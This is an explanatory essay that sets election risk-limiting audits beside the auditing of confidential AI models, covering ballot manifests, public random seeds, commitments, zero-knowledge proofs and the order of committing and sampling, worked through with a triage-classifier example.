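# Election risk-limiting audits as a precedent for publicly seeded sampling in model audits

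## Election audits, confidential models and the question of who picks the sample

A risk-limiting audit checks an election outcome and has a preset maximum chance of leaving a wrong outcome uncorrected. Election officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the sample never provides that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the race. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, credit the statistician Philip Stark with first describing the method in 2008. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* lists only seven American states that required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026, and thirty-six that required traditional ones. Traditional audits tend to recheck a set portion of the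 vote. California law, for example, had each county hand-count the ballots from 1% of its precincts (Lindeman and Stark, 2012). The sample size in a risk-limiting audit varies, because a close race takes more ballots to confirm than a landslide.

Companies that sell AI models face a similar demand for evidence, but a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its answers, are often a trade secret. A company can use cryptography to prove a test score to outsiders without showing them the weights. Someone still has to choose the test cases, just as election officials have long had to choose samples that the losing side will accept.

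### A risk-limiting audit in six steps

1. Store the paper. Officials keep the ballots under seal and log who handles them. A separate compliance audit checks that the paper ballots are complete and that officials kept them safe, so that a sample of them means something. Without convincing evidence on this point, Lindeman and Stark warn, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater".

2. List the ballots. The ballot manifest is the list of storage batches and the number of ballots in each, and officials draw the sample from it. In Lindeman and Stark's illustration, 71,026 ballots lie in 350 batches, with 227 in the first and 903 in the second. Ballot number 1,000 is then the 773rd ballot in batch 2. (An inaccurate manifest can spoil the guarantee.)

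3. Fix the reported result. The machines count the votes and officials announce who won. Some machines also keep a cast vote record, which is the machine's own record of how it read one ballot. If the audit will rely on these records, officials have to fix them before anyone knows which ballots will come up.

4. Draw a seed. The seed is the random number from which a program computes the whole sample. Colorado gets its seed from 20 public rolls of ten-sided dice, as *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) describes. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can rerun the program and check that officials pulled the right ballots.

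5. Read the sampled ballots. A polling audit uses only what the sampled ballots say, while a comparison audit compares each sampled ballot with its cast vote record. If the margin halves, a comparison audit needs roughly twice as many ballots and a polling audit roughly four times as many, by the formulas that Fuller and colleagues give. The catch with comparison is that officials must find the one sheet of paper that belongs to each record.

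6. Stop, or count everything. A stopping rule, set in advance, determines when the evidence is strong enough to end sampling. The sample can be tiny: Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots out of 13.7 million could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California at a 10% risk limit. If the evidence stays weak, officials go on to a full hand count. Verified Voting's *What is a Risk-Limiting Audit?*, a guide for newcomers, places that count before the certification of the results, while a correction can still take effect.

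### What the risk limit promises

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. It applies to every cause of a wrong outcome, from a misprogrammed scanner to deliberate fraud, provided the stored paper records are sound.

People sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong, an error that Lindeman and Stark single out. If one reported outcome in fifty is wrong and every race gets an audit with a 5% risk limit, the audits miss at most 5% of the wrong outcomes, so at most 0.1% of races end with the wrong winner.

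*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) defines a risk-limiting audit by two conditions. With a risk limit of α, the audit must lead to the correction of a wrong outcome with probability at least 1 − α, and it must never call for a change to a right one. The right outcome is the one a perfect hand count of the paper would show, even if somebody has swapped the ballots in storage, so the compliance audit has to come first. The audit also doesn't confirm the exact tally. It can correctly leave the outcome unchanged when a candidate with a reported lead of 4,000 votes really won by 3,600.

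Under their definition, officials with a 5% risk limit could spin a wheel that orders a full hand count 95% of the time and otherwise do nothing. This is a valid risk-limiting audit even when nobody reads a ballot, because the risk limit describes how a procedure performs over all possible draws. Practical methods meet the same limit with far less reading when the reported outcome is right, but they also depend on the draw. If one side can steer it, the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

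### Checking a model whose weights are secret

Suppose a company has built a triage classifier, a model that uses the notes on a patient arriving at a hospital to mark the case as urgent or not. The company is the model owner, the party that holds the secret model and wants it to pass the audit. It claims an error rate below 5%. The audit draws its sample from the test pool, a fixed set of 40,000 past cases with correct labels. The classifier meets the standard if it gets fewer than 2,000 of the 40,000 wrong.

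The owner first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing them, so that outsiders can detect a later change. The owner computes this value by feeding the weights and a secret random number into a public function. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, require the value to be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the owner can't feasibly find a second set of weights that fits the same value.

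Next, the owner runs the model on the test cases and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The public statement might be that the model with the committed weights gets 12 of these 500 cases wrong. The owner uses the weights and the random number to produce the proof but keeps them secret. Anyone who checks the proof can confirm that the score is genuine.

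*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a protocol for large language models. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test sequences. The auditor accepts if every cryptographic check passes and the score falls within a range the auditor set at the start. The commitment remains useful after the model passes. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that decides claims with a secret model, and describe how a customer can ask for proof that each decision came from the certified model.

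### A correct proof on badly chosen cases

All of this establishes a model's score only on the cases in the statement. A bad model can still pass, because its score on the rest of the pool is unknown.

Suppose the triage classifier is worse than its owner claims and makes 3,200 errors in the pool of 40,000 cases, or 8%. Of these errors, 600 are in 30,000 easy cases and 2,600 are in the other 10,000, which are hard. If the owner draws 500 cases from the easy ones, the classifier will get about 10 wrong. The owner can then report an error rate of 2% with a valid proof.

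The owner can do better still by running the classifier on the whole pool in private and submitting 500 cases that it gets right. Those answers establish only that the classifier gets at least 500 of the 40,000 cases right, which rules out an error rate above 98.75%. To establish the claim from cases it chose itself, the owner would have to prove 38,001 correct answers.

An auditor can push the result the other way by choosing hard cases. A better classifier with 1,200 errors (3%), 900 of them among the hard cases, meets the standard. But on a sample of 500 hard cases it will get about 45 wrong, or 9%, and the proof of that failing score is just as valid.

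The owner wants the model to pass because a pass means sales. The auditor's motive is less clear. An auditor who is paid by a competitor, or who stands to gain from a conspicuous failure, would have reason to pick unfair cases. This is an inference from the auditor's position, not a documented pattern, and Luck and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the protocol. An auditor could also be too obliging to the owner. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, point out that if one outside auditor draws the sample, everybody else has to trust that auditor not to collude or make mistakes.

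Random sampling doesn't remove the problem if the draw is private, because outsiders can't check it. Karamuk and colleagues make this objection to TRUCE, an earlier scheme for secret test sets. In TRUCE, the auditor uses its own randomness to sample the items to inspect, so third parties can't re-check the selection. Election audits address this with publicly seeded sampling. The seed is published after the list is final, so neither the owner nor the auditor can choose the sample, and anyone can recompute it.

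### Who has drawn the parallel, and who has tried it

Karamuk and colleagues explicitly compare their protocol to election audits. A data holder first publishes a commitment to every item in a private collection, such as a secret set of test questions for AI models. A randomness beacon then supplies the value that selects the items to reveal. The beacon is a service that publishes new random values on a schedule, and these can be checked afterwards but not predicted. Karamuk and colleagues describe one mode of the protocol as the risk-limiting pattern, in which a manifest is final before a public draw, with a beacon in place of dice. They rely on outside procedures to establish whether the collection is the right one, and cite the compliance audit as the election equivalent.

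In election audits, the secret is the data, and its holder reveals whatever the random draw selects. The owner of a triage classifier never reveals the weights, so the analogy also needs a zero-knowledge proof.

Karamuk and colleagues list earlier sources for the idea. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, combined commitments with fair random choices to oversee automated decisions. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer who works on voting, named a public beacon as an alternative to dice for election audits.

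Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, come closer to the case of a secret model. The parties first fix the model, the scoring rules and a program that generates test inputs. A later public value, such as a lottery result, determines the test set, which any auditor can rebuild. For data from a real population, they would need a trusted auditor to gather and publish the test set, an assumption they consider much less reasonable. This matters for the classifier because its pool consists of real patients. They also assume that the model stays the same during the audit, which a commitment would enforce.

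Neither paper reports a publicly seeded audit of a working model. Karamuk and colleagues tested their software with three local servers and a live beacon, but the current version has not gone into production, and they have yet to take measurements from a planned video benchmark. They add that Couteau and colleagues report no implementation. Somebody may have run such an audit elsewhere, but these proposals give no results to learn from, whereas elections do. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) shows state employees rolling 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026 to start a record 20 risk-limiting audits.

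### The triage audit with a public draw

For the classifier, the auditors would publish a final numbered list of the 40,000 cases, and the owner would commit to the weights and state the claim. The public seed would appear only after that, and it would select the cases on which the owner must prove the classifier's answers. In a model audit, the risk limit is the largest allowed chance of passing a model that fails the standard. Here it is 5%, and it applies to a classifier with 2,000 errors or more. The other 5% in the example is a separate limit on how often the classifier may be wrong about a patient.

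A model audit can keep the promise never to overturn a correct outcome only if it also copies the last step of an election audit, which is to count every ballot when the sample leaves doubt. An audit that failed the classifier on a doubtful sample would sometimes reject one that meets the standard. The equivalent of a full hand count is a proof covering all 40,000 cases, and because zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation, this fallback could be the most computationally demanding part of the audit. Even then, the proof would establish only the error rate on the pool, which may differ from the rate on new data. In a setting where the model's maker knew the audit data in advance, Luck and colleagues got a model through an audit with over 99% accuracy, though it scored under 30% on fresh data.

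With those reservations, the parts of the two audits match up as follows.

| Election audit | Audit of the triage classifier |
|---|---|
| Paper ballot | One test case with its correct label |
| Ballot manifest | Numbered list of the 40,000 cases in the test pool |
| Reported winner | Claimed error rate below 5%, for the weights behind the commitment |
| Cast vote record | The owner's committed record of the classifier's answer to one case |
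| Public dice roll | Dice roll or beacon value that appears after the commitment |
| Reading a sampled ballot by eye | Zero-knowledge proof of the classifier's answer, which auditors set against the label |
| Risk limit: largest chance of leaving a wrong winner in place | Largest chance of passing a classifier with 2,000 or more errors (5%) |
| Full hand count | Proof covering all 40,000 cases |
| Compliance audit | Check that the pool is complete and its labels are sound |

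## Fixing the list to be sampled: ballot manifests and pools of test items

A random draw yields only numbers, and officials need a list that leads from each number to one sheet of paper. The ballot manifest is that list. Take a small county that stores 1,500 ballots in four batches:

| Batch | Storage box | Ballots in batch | Ballot numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 412 | 1 to 412 |
| B | 1 | 388 | 413 to 800 |
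| C | 2 | 250 | 801 to 1,050 |
| D | 3 | 450 | 1,051 to 1,500 |

If the draw gives 900, officials subtract the 800 ballots in batches A and B, open box 2 and take the 100th ballot in batch C. If the manifest's counts are right, every ballot has exactly one number and therefore the same chance of selection. But if batch C holds 260 ballots and the manifest lists only 250, ten ballots have no number and can't be selected.

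The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires a county's ballot manifest to list the scanner, the batch, the number of ballot cards in the batch and the storage container. A card is one sheet of paper, so a two-sheet ballot counts as two cards. The county must also keep the cards in the order in which it scanned them, because otherwise "the 100th card" would not identify a particular card.

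Colorado counties then send the state the manifest and its hash, a short string of characters that a public function computes from the file. If anyone later changes a single figure in the manifest, the hash no longer matches. The deadline is the tenth day after the election, three days before the public dice roll.

### Why the count can't come from the voting machine

Colorado and California both forbid copying the manifest's batch sizes from a scanner's memory, though this would be convenient because the scanner already counts the ballots it reads. The California Secretary of State's regulations, *Risk Limiting Audits*, require a manifest "created without reliance on the voting system".

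The audit is meant to catch a broken or hacked scanner. If the scanner also supplies the batch sizes, one fault can corrupt both the result and the list that officials use to check it. Colorado requires counties to confirm that the number of cast vote records equals the number of cards in the manifest. If the manifest were copied from the machine, this test would compare the machine's figure with itself.

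So people have to count the paper ballots. This adds little work for postal votes, since staff open every envelope anyway, but it is an extra job where voters feed their own ballots into a scanner at the polling place. The number of voters who signed in gives a useful upper limit on the total, although it doesn't show which box the ballots are in.

### How a few miscounted ballots defeat an audit

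Fuller and colleagues show the danger with an election of 100 ballots, split into a batch of 49 that are all for candidate W and a batch of 51 that are all for candidate L. L won by two votes, but the machines report W as the winner.

Suppose officials run a polling audit with a manifest that swaps the sizes of the two batches, 51 and 49. The total of 100 is still correct, and each batch is off by only two ballots. The officials choose a batch with probability proportional to its listed size, then pull a ballot from anywhere in the stack. They will pick the W batch 51% of the time, so the sampled ballots will show W ahead by 2 percentage points on average. A larger sample will only strengthen the evidence for the wrong winner.

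The effect of the trick depends on how much vote shares differ between batches. If W had 60% of the vote in one batch and 40% in the other, the same error in the batch sizes would move the expected margin by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the example. Real batches do differ. In Connecticut's 2024 presidential vote, Fuller and colleagues found that 26% of batches had a margin that differed by 30% from the statewide margin.

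A comparison audit can also miss ballots that are absent from both the manifest and the cast vote records. Suppose the manifest lists 47 ballots in the L batch instead of 51, and the machine keeps cast vote records for only those 47. W then leads by 2.1% across 96 records. Officials could check all 96 against the matching paper and find no mistakes, because every record is accurate and the four ballots that would reverse the result have no records. An attacker could take these four from any batch, so the distribution of votes across batches doesn't matter here.

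Inflating a batch doesn't help an attacker in a comparison audit, because a record without a ballot counts as an error. It does help when officials start from the ballot instead of the record, a method Fuller and colleagues call direct ballot selection. Officials pull a random ballot, read the identifier the scanner printed on it, and look up the matching record. The method is designed for polling-place scanners, which drop ballots into a bin in random order to protect vote secrecy, so finding a particular ballot can mean searching half a batch. If the attacker adds four invented records for W, the W batch appears to hold 53 ballots and W appears to lead by about 1.9%. Officials can't pull a ballot for an invented record, because none exists.

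In each case the errors are about as large as the margin. Errors of that size might not matter in a landslide, but they can make a manifest useless in a close race.

### Counting a missing ballot as the worst possible ballot

Bañuelos and Stark (2012) write in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* that election offices are generally good at keeping track of paper, but that a few ballots from one precinct are sometimes filed with another's, which makes both counts wrong. They also cite press reports of much worse cases, including a recount in Bridgeport, Connecticut.

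Their remedy applies when officials can't find a ballot that was drawn. For example, the draw might give number 17,256, which the manifest places at position 142 in the 89th batch, when that batch holds only 140 ballots. Officials must then act as though they had found the ballot most damaging to the reported winner, rather than simply draw again. In a polling audit, the missing ballot counts as a valid vote for every losing candidate. In a comparison audit, it counts as a ballot that the machine recorded for the winner but that shows a vote for a loser, an error of two votes in the margin.

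The 100-ballot election shows why this works. With the batch sizes listed as 51 and 49, numbers 1 to 49 match ballots for W. Numbers 50 and 51 match no ballot, so they count as votes for L. Numbers 52 to 100 match 49 ballots for L. The sample is therefore drawn as if there were 49 votes for W and 51 for L, which is the true result.

More generally, if the total is right, each empty position in one batch is matched by a ballot in another batch that can't be drawn. Treating the empty position as the worst possible ballot is at least as strict as examining that ballot would have been, so the audit is at least as likely to reach a full hand count as it would be with a correct manifest. But the rule requires officials to count down to the numbered position. If they pull a ballot from anywhere in the stack, they won't notice that the last two are missing.

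Sometimes whole groups of ballots are missing from the list. Officials then need an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, according to Bañuelos and Stark. Pollbook signatures are a good source for this limit. The number of registered voters is also an upper limit, but a weak one. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and there can't be more than 24,000, officials draw from 1 to 24,000. They treat any draw from the last 1,629 numbers, which match no listed ballot, as the worst case, so they don't need to know how many unlisted ballots exist.

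This protects the risk limit, but a loose upper limit can mean counting many more ballots. In a comparison audit, 1,629 possible ballots at two votes each could erase a lead of up to 3,258 votes, so an audit of a closer race will almost certainly end in a full hand count. Fuller and colleagues tested a similar rule in simulations and found that it worked only when the uncertainty about the total was less than a fifth of the margin. For a 3% margin, that means knowing the total to within 0.6%.

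Bañuelos and Stark also think that in some cases officials should investigate before they rely on any sample. One is when the gap between the number of voters and the number of ballots in the manifest is large enough to change the outcome. For example, 100 voters may have signed in while the manifest lists 96 ballots, in a race with a two-vote margin. Another is when the manifest lists more ballots than there were voters, which suggests that somebody has stuffed the ballot box. They offer no statistical remedy for that problem.

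### What the counting costs, and a cheaper test

Counting every sheet by hand for the manifest takes far longer than reading the sampled ballots. Fuller and colleagues estimate that one person can set up and count 1,158 ballots an hour, which is within the range Connecticut measured in a pilot. Rhode Island reached 4,800 an hour in its pilot, but with a method that relied on software. At 1,158 an hour, a manifest for California's 16.1 million ballots takes nearly 14,000 hours. The sample for a comparison audit at a 3% margin is 263 ballots, which would take less than five hours at about a minute each. In Fuller and colleagues' model, the manifest takes 95% to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins.

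They propose a cheaper way that uses the machine's batch sizes without trusting them:

1. Officials estimate the size of every batch by weighing it or measuring the height of the stack. This is quick, and in the main simulations it has to be accurate to within about 5%.

2. They compare these estimates with the machine's figures. If any batch differs by more than about 5%, the test fails. If all of them agree, no machine figure can be more than 10% from the truth.

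3. They choose some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to come up, and count those by hand. The machine's figures for these batches have to be almost exactly right, and for a batch of 100 ballots they have to match to the last sheet. A single bad batch makes the audit inconclusive.

If a share p of the ballots is in miscounted batches, the chance that k random choices all miss those batches is (1 − p)^k. At a 3% margin, California needs to hand count about 21,000 ballots, or about 23 batches of average size. If 20% of the state's ballots were in miscounted batches, 23 choices would miss all of those batches less than 1% of the time. Since the weighing has already limited the error in each batch to 10%, miscounts in those batches could change the total by only about 2%, which is less than the margin.

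The remaining uncertainty has a price, because officials have to read a larger sample to make up for it. For California at a 3% margin, Fuller and colleagues arrive at these figures:

| Type of audit | Ballots counted for the manifest | Sample with a full manifest | Sample with a tested manifest | Total time falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 21,000 | 263 | 836 | 438 |
| Polling | 189,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 | 27 |
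| Direct selection | 284,000 | 69,000 | 94,000 | 10 |

The comparison audit now takes 32 hours in all. Direct selection gains the least because officials must also check that no two ballots carry the same identifier, and the sample for that check grows with the size of the election.

These times come from a model, not a real audit. The method also stops helping in very close races. The model goes back to a full count of the paper for direct selection at margins below 0.5% in elections of almost every size, and for polling audits of fewer than a million ballots at margins of 1% or less. The rough estimates must also be trustworthy, so whoever does the weighing can't take the numbers from the scanner.

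### Listing 40,000 patient cases without showing them

The triage classifier's test pool also needs a list, but this one can't simply be published because the cases are medical records. The owner also shouldn't see the cases before committing to its model, since it could otherwise train the classifier on the answers.

Karamuk and colleagues solve this with salted hashes. For each case, the auditors put the patient notes and the correct label in one file and compute the file's hash, h. They then draw a secret random number, the salt s, and publish a second hash:

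c = SHA-256(tag ‖ s ‖ h)

SHA-256 is a standard public hash function, the tag is a fixed piece of text, and ‖ means the pieces are joined end to end. Line 1 of the published list holds the value c for case 1, and so on down to line 40,000. If the draw later selects case 17,256, the auditors reveal its file and salt to whoever checks the audit. That person recomputes the hash and compares it with line 17,256.

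The salt is necessary because triage notes are short and repetitive. Without it, the owner could write out thousands of likely notes, hash each one and look for matches in the list. The label has to be in the file so that nobody can change the "correct" answer after seeing the classifier's output.

All this takes very little work compared with counting paper. The whole list takes up about 2.7 megabytes at the 67 bytes per item that Karamuk and colleagues report, and their software prepares a list of 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop. Each case has its own line, so there are no batch sizes to get wrong.

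Once the list of hashes is public, nobody can replace a hard case with an easy one, or add or remove a case, without the change showing. But the hashes don't show how the auditors put the pool together, so Karamuk and colleagues leave its completeness to outside checks.

In the example from the previous section, the bad classifier makes 3,200 errors in 40,000 cases, or 8%, and 2,600 of these are among the 10,000 hard cases. Suppose whoever compiles the pool quietly drops 6,000 of the hard cases before hashing. The classifier now makes about 1,640 errors in 34,000 cases, or 4.8%, and meets the standard, even though every hash is valid and the draw can be fair. This is the same trick as with the four ballots that had no cast vote record.

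Outsiders also can't tell from the list whether an easy case appears twice, because the same case with two different salts produces two unrelated lines. They might notice once the sampled cases are opened. If half the pool were a copy of the other half, a random sample of 500 would contain an average of about three matching pairs. Copying only a few cases would probably go unnoticed, but it would barely change the error rate.

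### What could replace the voters' signatures

In an election, the pollbook gives officials a count that the voting machines didn't produce. A test pool needs a similarly independent record, made for another purpose by people with no stake in the audit, and preferably before anyone planned to test a model.

The hospital's register of arrivals is probably the best candidate for the classifier. Staff enter each patient at the front desk because the hospital has to treat and bill them. If the register lists 40,000 patients for the period and the published list has 34,000 lines, 6,000 cases are missing.

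The auditors could then apply the rule for missing ballots. They would draw numbers from 1 to 40,000 and count every number above 34,000 as a wrong answer by the classifier, without having to find out which patients were left out or why. The error count would rise from 1,640 to 7,640, or 19%, and the classifier would no longer pass.

Missing records also cause problems when the pool is honest. The better classifier from the previous section has an error rate of 3%. If 400 records are lost at random, the rule raises this to about 4%, which still meets the standard. If 1,000 are lost, the rate rises to 5.4%, and the audit can't confirm a good classifier. As with ballots, the gap between the list and the independent count has to be small compared with the difference between the model's error rate and the limit.

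A count is also weaker evidence than a list of names. Somebody could replace 6,000 hard cases with 6,000 easy ones from another hospital, and the total would still be 40,000. To catch this, auditors would have to trace sampled cases back to individual entries in the register. They should also pick patients at random from the register and check that each is on the list.

Many AI tests have no outside record of how many questions they should contain. If a company writes 5,000 exam questions for a chatbot, the questions it discarded while writing them are not recorded, and it isn't clear what would make the list complete.

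### Letting the clients keep the record

A classifier in daily use raises a different difficulty, because usually only its owner has a full log of its cases. Suppose it classifies 40,000 patients in three months, and auditors want to check the results. The owner could delete or rewrite awkward cases before publishing any hashes.

The hospitals can prevent this by keeping commitments to their own queries, a method that researchers have developed for fairness certificates that cover a model while it is in use:

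1. A hospital sends the classifier a patient's notes with a digital signature, and the owner returns a signed answer.

2. The hospital hashes the notes and the answer together with a random value and files this hash with the auditors, who learn nothing about the patient from it.

3. At the end of the period, the owner commits to its complete log.

4. The auditors select entries at random. For each one, the owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the entry matches the hash the hospital filed, and that the committed model really produces that answer.

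The owner can no longer rewrite an entry, because it would have to find different notes with the same hash. It can't drop one unnoticed either, since the auditors know how many hashes the hospitals filed. Like a pollbook, the hashes provide a count to check the list against, but they also fix the content of each case. If an entry doesn't match, the owner can produce the hospital's signed query and the hospital can produce the owner's signed answer, which shows who changed something.

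A few hundred random checks can be enough to detect changes that would make a failing classifier appear to pass. Suppose a standard allows the rates at which the classifier marks men and women as urgent to differ by at most 5 percentage points. In a log with 20,000 of each, it has marked 30% of the men and 22% of the women, a gap of 8 points. The owner would have to alter at least 600 entries to reduce the gap to 5. If it alters 600 women's entries and the auditors check 200 of the women's entries at random, they will miss every altered one only about 0.2% of the time. Spreading the changes over both groups doesn't help the owner if the auditors also check 200 men's entries.

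This example uses a fairness standard because auditors can compute the difference between two groups from the classifier's answers alone, which are in the log. To compute an error rate, they would also need the correct answers, which doctors may not know until days later. The hospitals would have to file those answers separately, and the auditors would have to trust that the doctors hadn't simply followed the classifier.

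The scheme also depends on the hospitals being real and independent of the owner. An owner that could register invented hospitals could fill the log with easy patients, much like stuffing a ballot box. A hospital that colludes with the owner could file false hashes, and a hospital that forgets to file hashes leaves entries that nobody can check. The auditors therefore need a verified list of client hospitals, just as an election needs a register of voters.

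### Lists that close and populations that don't

A manifest can only list things that already exist. This suits elections because the set of valid ballots is eventually complete, though officials may want to start the audit before then. The California Secretary of State's rules let a county that has scanned 900,000 of its million cards begin with a manifest of those 900,000. If another 97,000 cards turn out to be valid, they go into new containers, and the final manifest keeps every old line and adds new ones, for a total of 997,000 cards. Nobody may add a card to a container already on the manifest, so cards already numbered keep their numbers.

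A log of queries can grow in the same way. The auditors could close the list at the end of each quarter, audit that quarter's queries and then start a new section. Each audit would cover a finite set of patients whom the classifier has already processed.

Hospitals considering buying the classifier care more about next year's patients, whom nobody can list yet. Couteau and colleagues don't need a list because they generate their test inputs with a program, but hospitals can't generate their future patients this way.

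The risk limit applies only to the listed cases. The better classifier gets 1% of easy cases and 9% of hard cases wrong, or 3% overall when a quarter of the patients are hard cases. In a specialist hospital where 60% are hard cases, the same classifier with the same weights would get 5.8% wrong. The earlier audit would still be correct about its 40,000 patients, but the new hospital would need its own pool.

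## Committing to results and models before the draw

A complete list doesn't protect an audit if somebody can still alter the items on it after learning which ones the draw will select. Before anyone can know the sample, officials must therefore finalize everything that somebody could change to suit it. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten (2008) state this rule for elections in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*. They want officials to wait until all results are "irrevocably committed" before producing the seed, because a cheat who could still change results afterwards would know exactly which ones the audit will check.

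Suppose an insider in the previous section's small county, which has 1,500 ballots, wants to switch 60 cast vote records from the loser to the winner. If the insider does this before the draw, a comparison audit of 100 random ballots has less than a 2% chance of missing all 60. If the insider can wait until after the draw, all 60 can come from the 1,400 ballots outside the sample, and the audit will find none of them, even though the draw is just as random.

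Calandrino and colleagues apply the same rule to the numbering of the ballots, since otherwise people could argue about which ballot is number 900. They also want a new seed whenever officials need a new set of random numbers. Officials can publish a seed at once if they generate it after the results are final. A seed chosen earlier would have to stay secret, and everybody would have to trust the people who hold it.

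### Colorado's calendar

The Colorado Secretary of State's audit rule counts its deadlines from election day. For the election of November 4, 2025, they fell on these dates:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| October 3 | The state publishes the risk limits |
| November 7, 5 p.m. | The state names the contests it will audit |
| November 14, 2 p.m. | Counties upload their manifests, cast vote records and results |
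| November 17 | Members of the public roll the dice for the seed |
| November 17, 11:59 p.m. | The state publishes the list of ballot cards to pull |

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) set the dice roll for 10 a.m., so the counties' files were due 68 hours earlier. The state kept the same gap for the 2026 primary, when counting ran until July 10 and the roll was on July 13, according to the local paper Yellow Scene (2026).

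Before uploading its cast vote records, a county must check that the votes in them add up to the totals in its results report. It then hashes the file, as it does with the manifest. A county whose machines can't export these records runs a polling audit instead, and uploads its manifest and vote totals by the same deadline.

A hash protects only a file, not the paper ballots. After the dice roll, an insider who knows the sample and can open the ballot boxes could swap a few ballots to match false records. Colorado relies on physical security to guard against this, and audit board members from different parties must check the seals on each container against the custody log.

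The Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025) adds an earlier upload on election night, when counties send the state a hashed export of their cast vote records so that the state can estimate sample sizes and choose contests. The state could also compare this early copy with the later one.

One drawback of a firm deadline is that a county may leave provisional ballots out of the tabulation it uploads on the tenth day, and then no draw can select them.

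The secretary of state may also change any of these requirements by order. In 2022 an order put the dice roll on the tenth day after the election, and the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2022) set it for 10 a.m. Under the current rule, that would be four hours before the counties' files are due, so an order that moves the roll this early must also move the filing deadline.

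Other states have allowed less time. Under an earlier version of the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 434-261-116*, counties that ran polling audits filed their manifests by 5 p.m. on the sixth day, and the state drew the seed on the seventh. This schedule still put the filing before the draw, but it left officials only one night to follow up with a county whose file was late or faulty.

### When the seed comes before the stack

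A seed can be drawn too early even if nobody changes a vote or a count. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* proposes that poll workers start the audit in each polling place on election night, before a ballot manifest exists. Every ballot has the same small chance of selection, such as 1%, and the seed determines how many ballots the workers skip before taking the next one.

In a stack of 800 ballots, the workers might have to take the ones at positions 61, 143, 290 and five others. Anyone who knows the seed can work out these positions. If the state has already rolled the dice that set the seed for all its polling places, a dishonest worker who is still stacking the ballots can put eight votes for the favoured candidate in those positions. The sample will then be unanimous, however the other 792 ballots are marked.

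*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* therefore suggests that each polling place generate its own seed once its ballots are in order. Colorado's single seed avoids this problem as long as counties keep the cards in scanning order and finish the manifest before the roll. But with local seeds, no observer can be in every polling place on election night.

### Models that have met the test before

In a model audit, the weights are the main thing to commit to before the draw. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for proving that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy, and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. Most of the six are vulnerable because the owner may know the test data before it has to commit to a model. Three of the papers don't describe their procedure in enough detail to be sure, but they suggest audits on public datasets, which any owner can study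 beforehand.

One of the six, which certifies that the owner used a privacy-protecting training method, fails for another reason. It involves no test data. The owner chooses the training data, so a commitment before the draw wouldn't fix it.

Luck and colleagues accept the cryptography in these schemes, but show that an owner who knows the test cases in advance can prepare a model for them. This is how the model mentioned earlier could pass with over 99% accuracy and score under 30% on fresh data. In other experiments, models treated men and women almost the same during the audit but showed a nearly complete difference in treatment outside it. Attacks on both accuracy and fairness audits worked even when the owner knew only a small part of the test data.

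Extra checks didn't help much. The attack on accuracy also works against a scheme in which the owner proves that it trained the model correctly. Standard statistical tests of whether the training data and audit data came from the same source regularly detected no difference.

The evidence is strongest for decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Luck and colleagues have only preliminary experiments on neural networks, so it's less clear how large the gap could become for a classifier that reads patients' notes. They also say that companies auditing another company's model typically show it the test data, with nothing to ensure that the model is already final.

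### Commit, sample, prove

Their remedy puts the steps in the order that elections use:

1. The owner commits to the weights and sends the commitment to the auditor.

2. The auditor draws n test cases at random from the population of interest and sends them to the owner.

3. The owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind the commitment meets the standard on these cases.

4. The auditor checks the proof and passes or fails the model.

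To audit accuracy, the parties choose an error rate t that a good model should achieve and a margin δ for the luck of the draw. The rule is then:

- Pass the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ.
- Conclude from a pass that its true error rate is at most t + 2δ.
- The chance of failing a model with a true error rate of t or less is at most 2exp(−2nδ²), and so is the chance of passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ.

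The first δ keeps a good model from failing because of an unlucky sample, and the second allows for the chance that a bad model draws a lucky sample. Between t and t + 2δ, the rule guarantees neither a pass nor a fail.

The formula comes from a standard bound on how far the average of n independent draws can stray from the true average. It applies only if the model was final before the draw. Each sampled case then has a chance of exposing an error equal to the model's true error rate. If the owner can adjust the weights to fit the sample, the error rate on the sample no longer bounds the true error rate, however large n is.

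Luck and colleagues give two examples: 10,000 cases with δ = 0.02 and 40,000 cases with δ = 0.01. In both, nδ² is 4, so the limit is 2exp(−8), or about 0.0007, which agrees with their statement that both error chances are below 0.001. Halving the margin while keeping the same limit takes four times as many cases.

For the triage classifier, t + 2δ has to equal 5% to establish the owner's claim. With δ at 1%, t is 3%, and the classifier passes if it gets at most 4% of the sample wrong. If t were 5% with the same δ, the audit could only show that the error rate is at most 7%. Under the formula, 18,500 cases, almost half the pool, are enough to meet the 5% risk limit. With only 500 cases, δ would have to be about 6%, and even a perfect score couldn't establish the claim.

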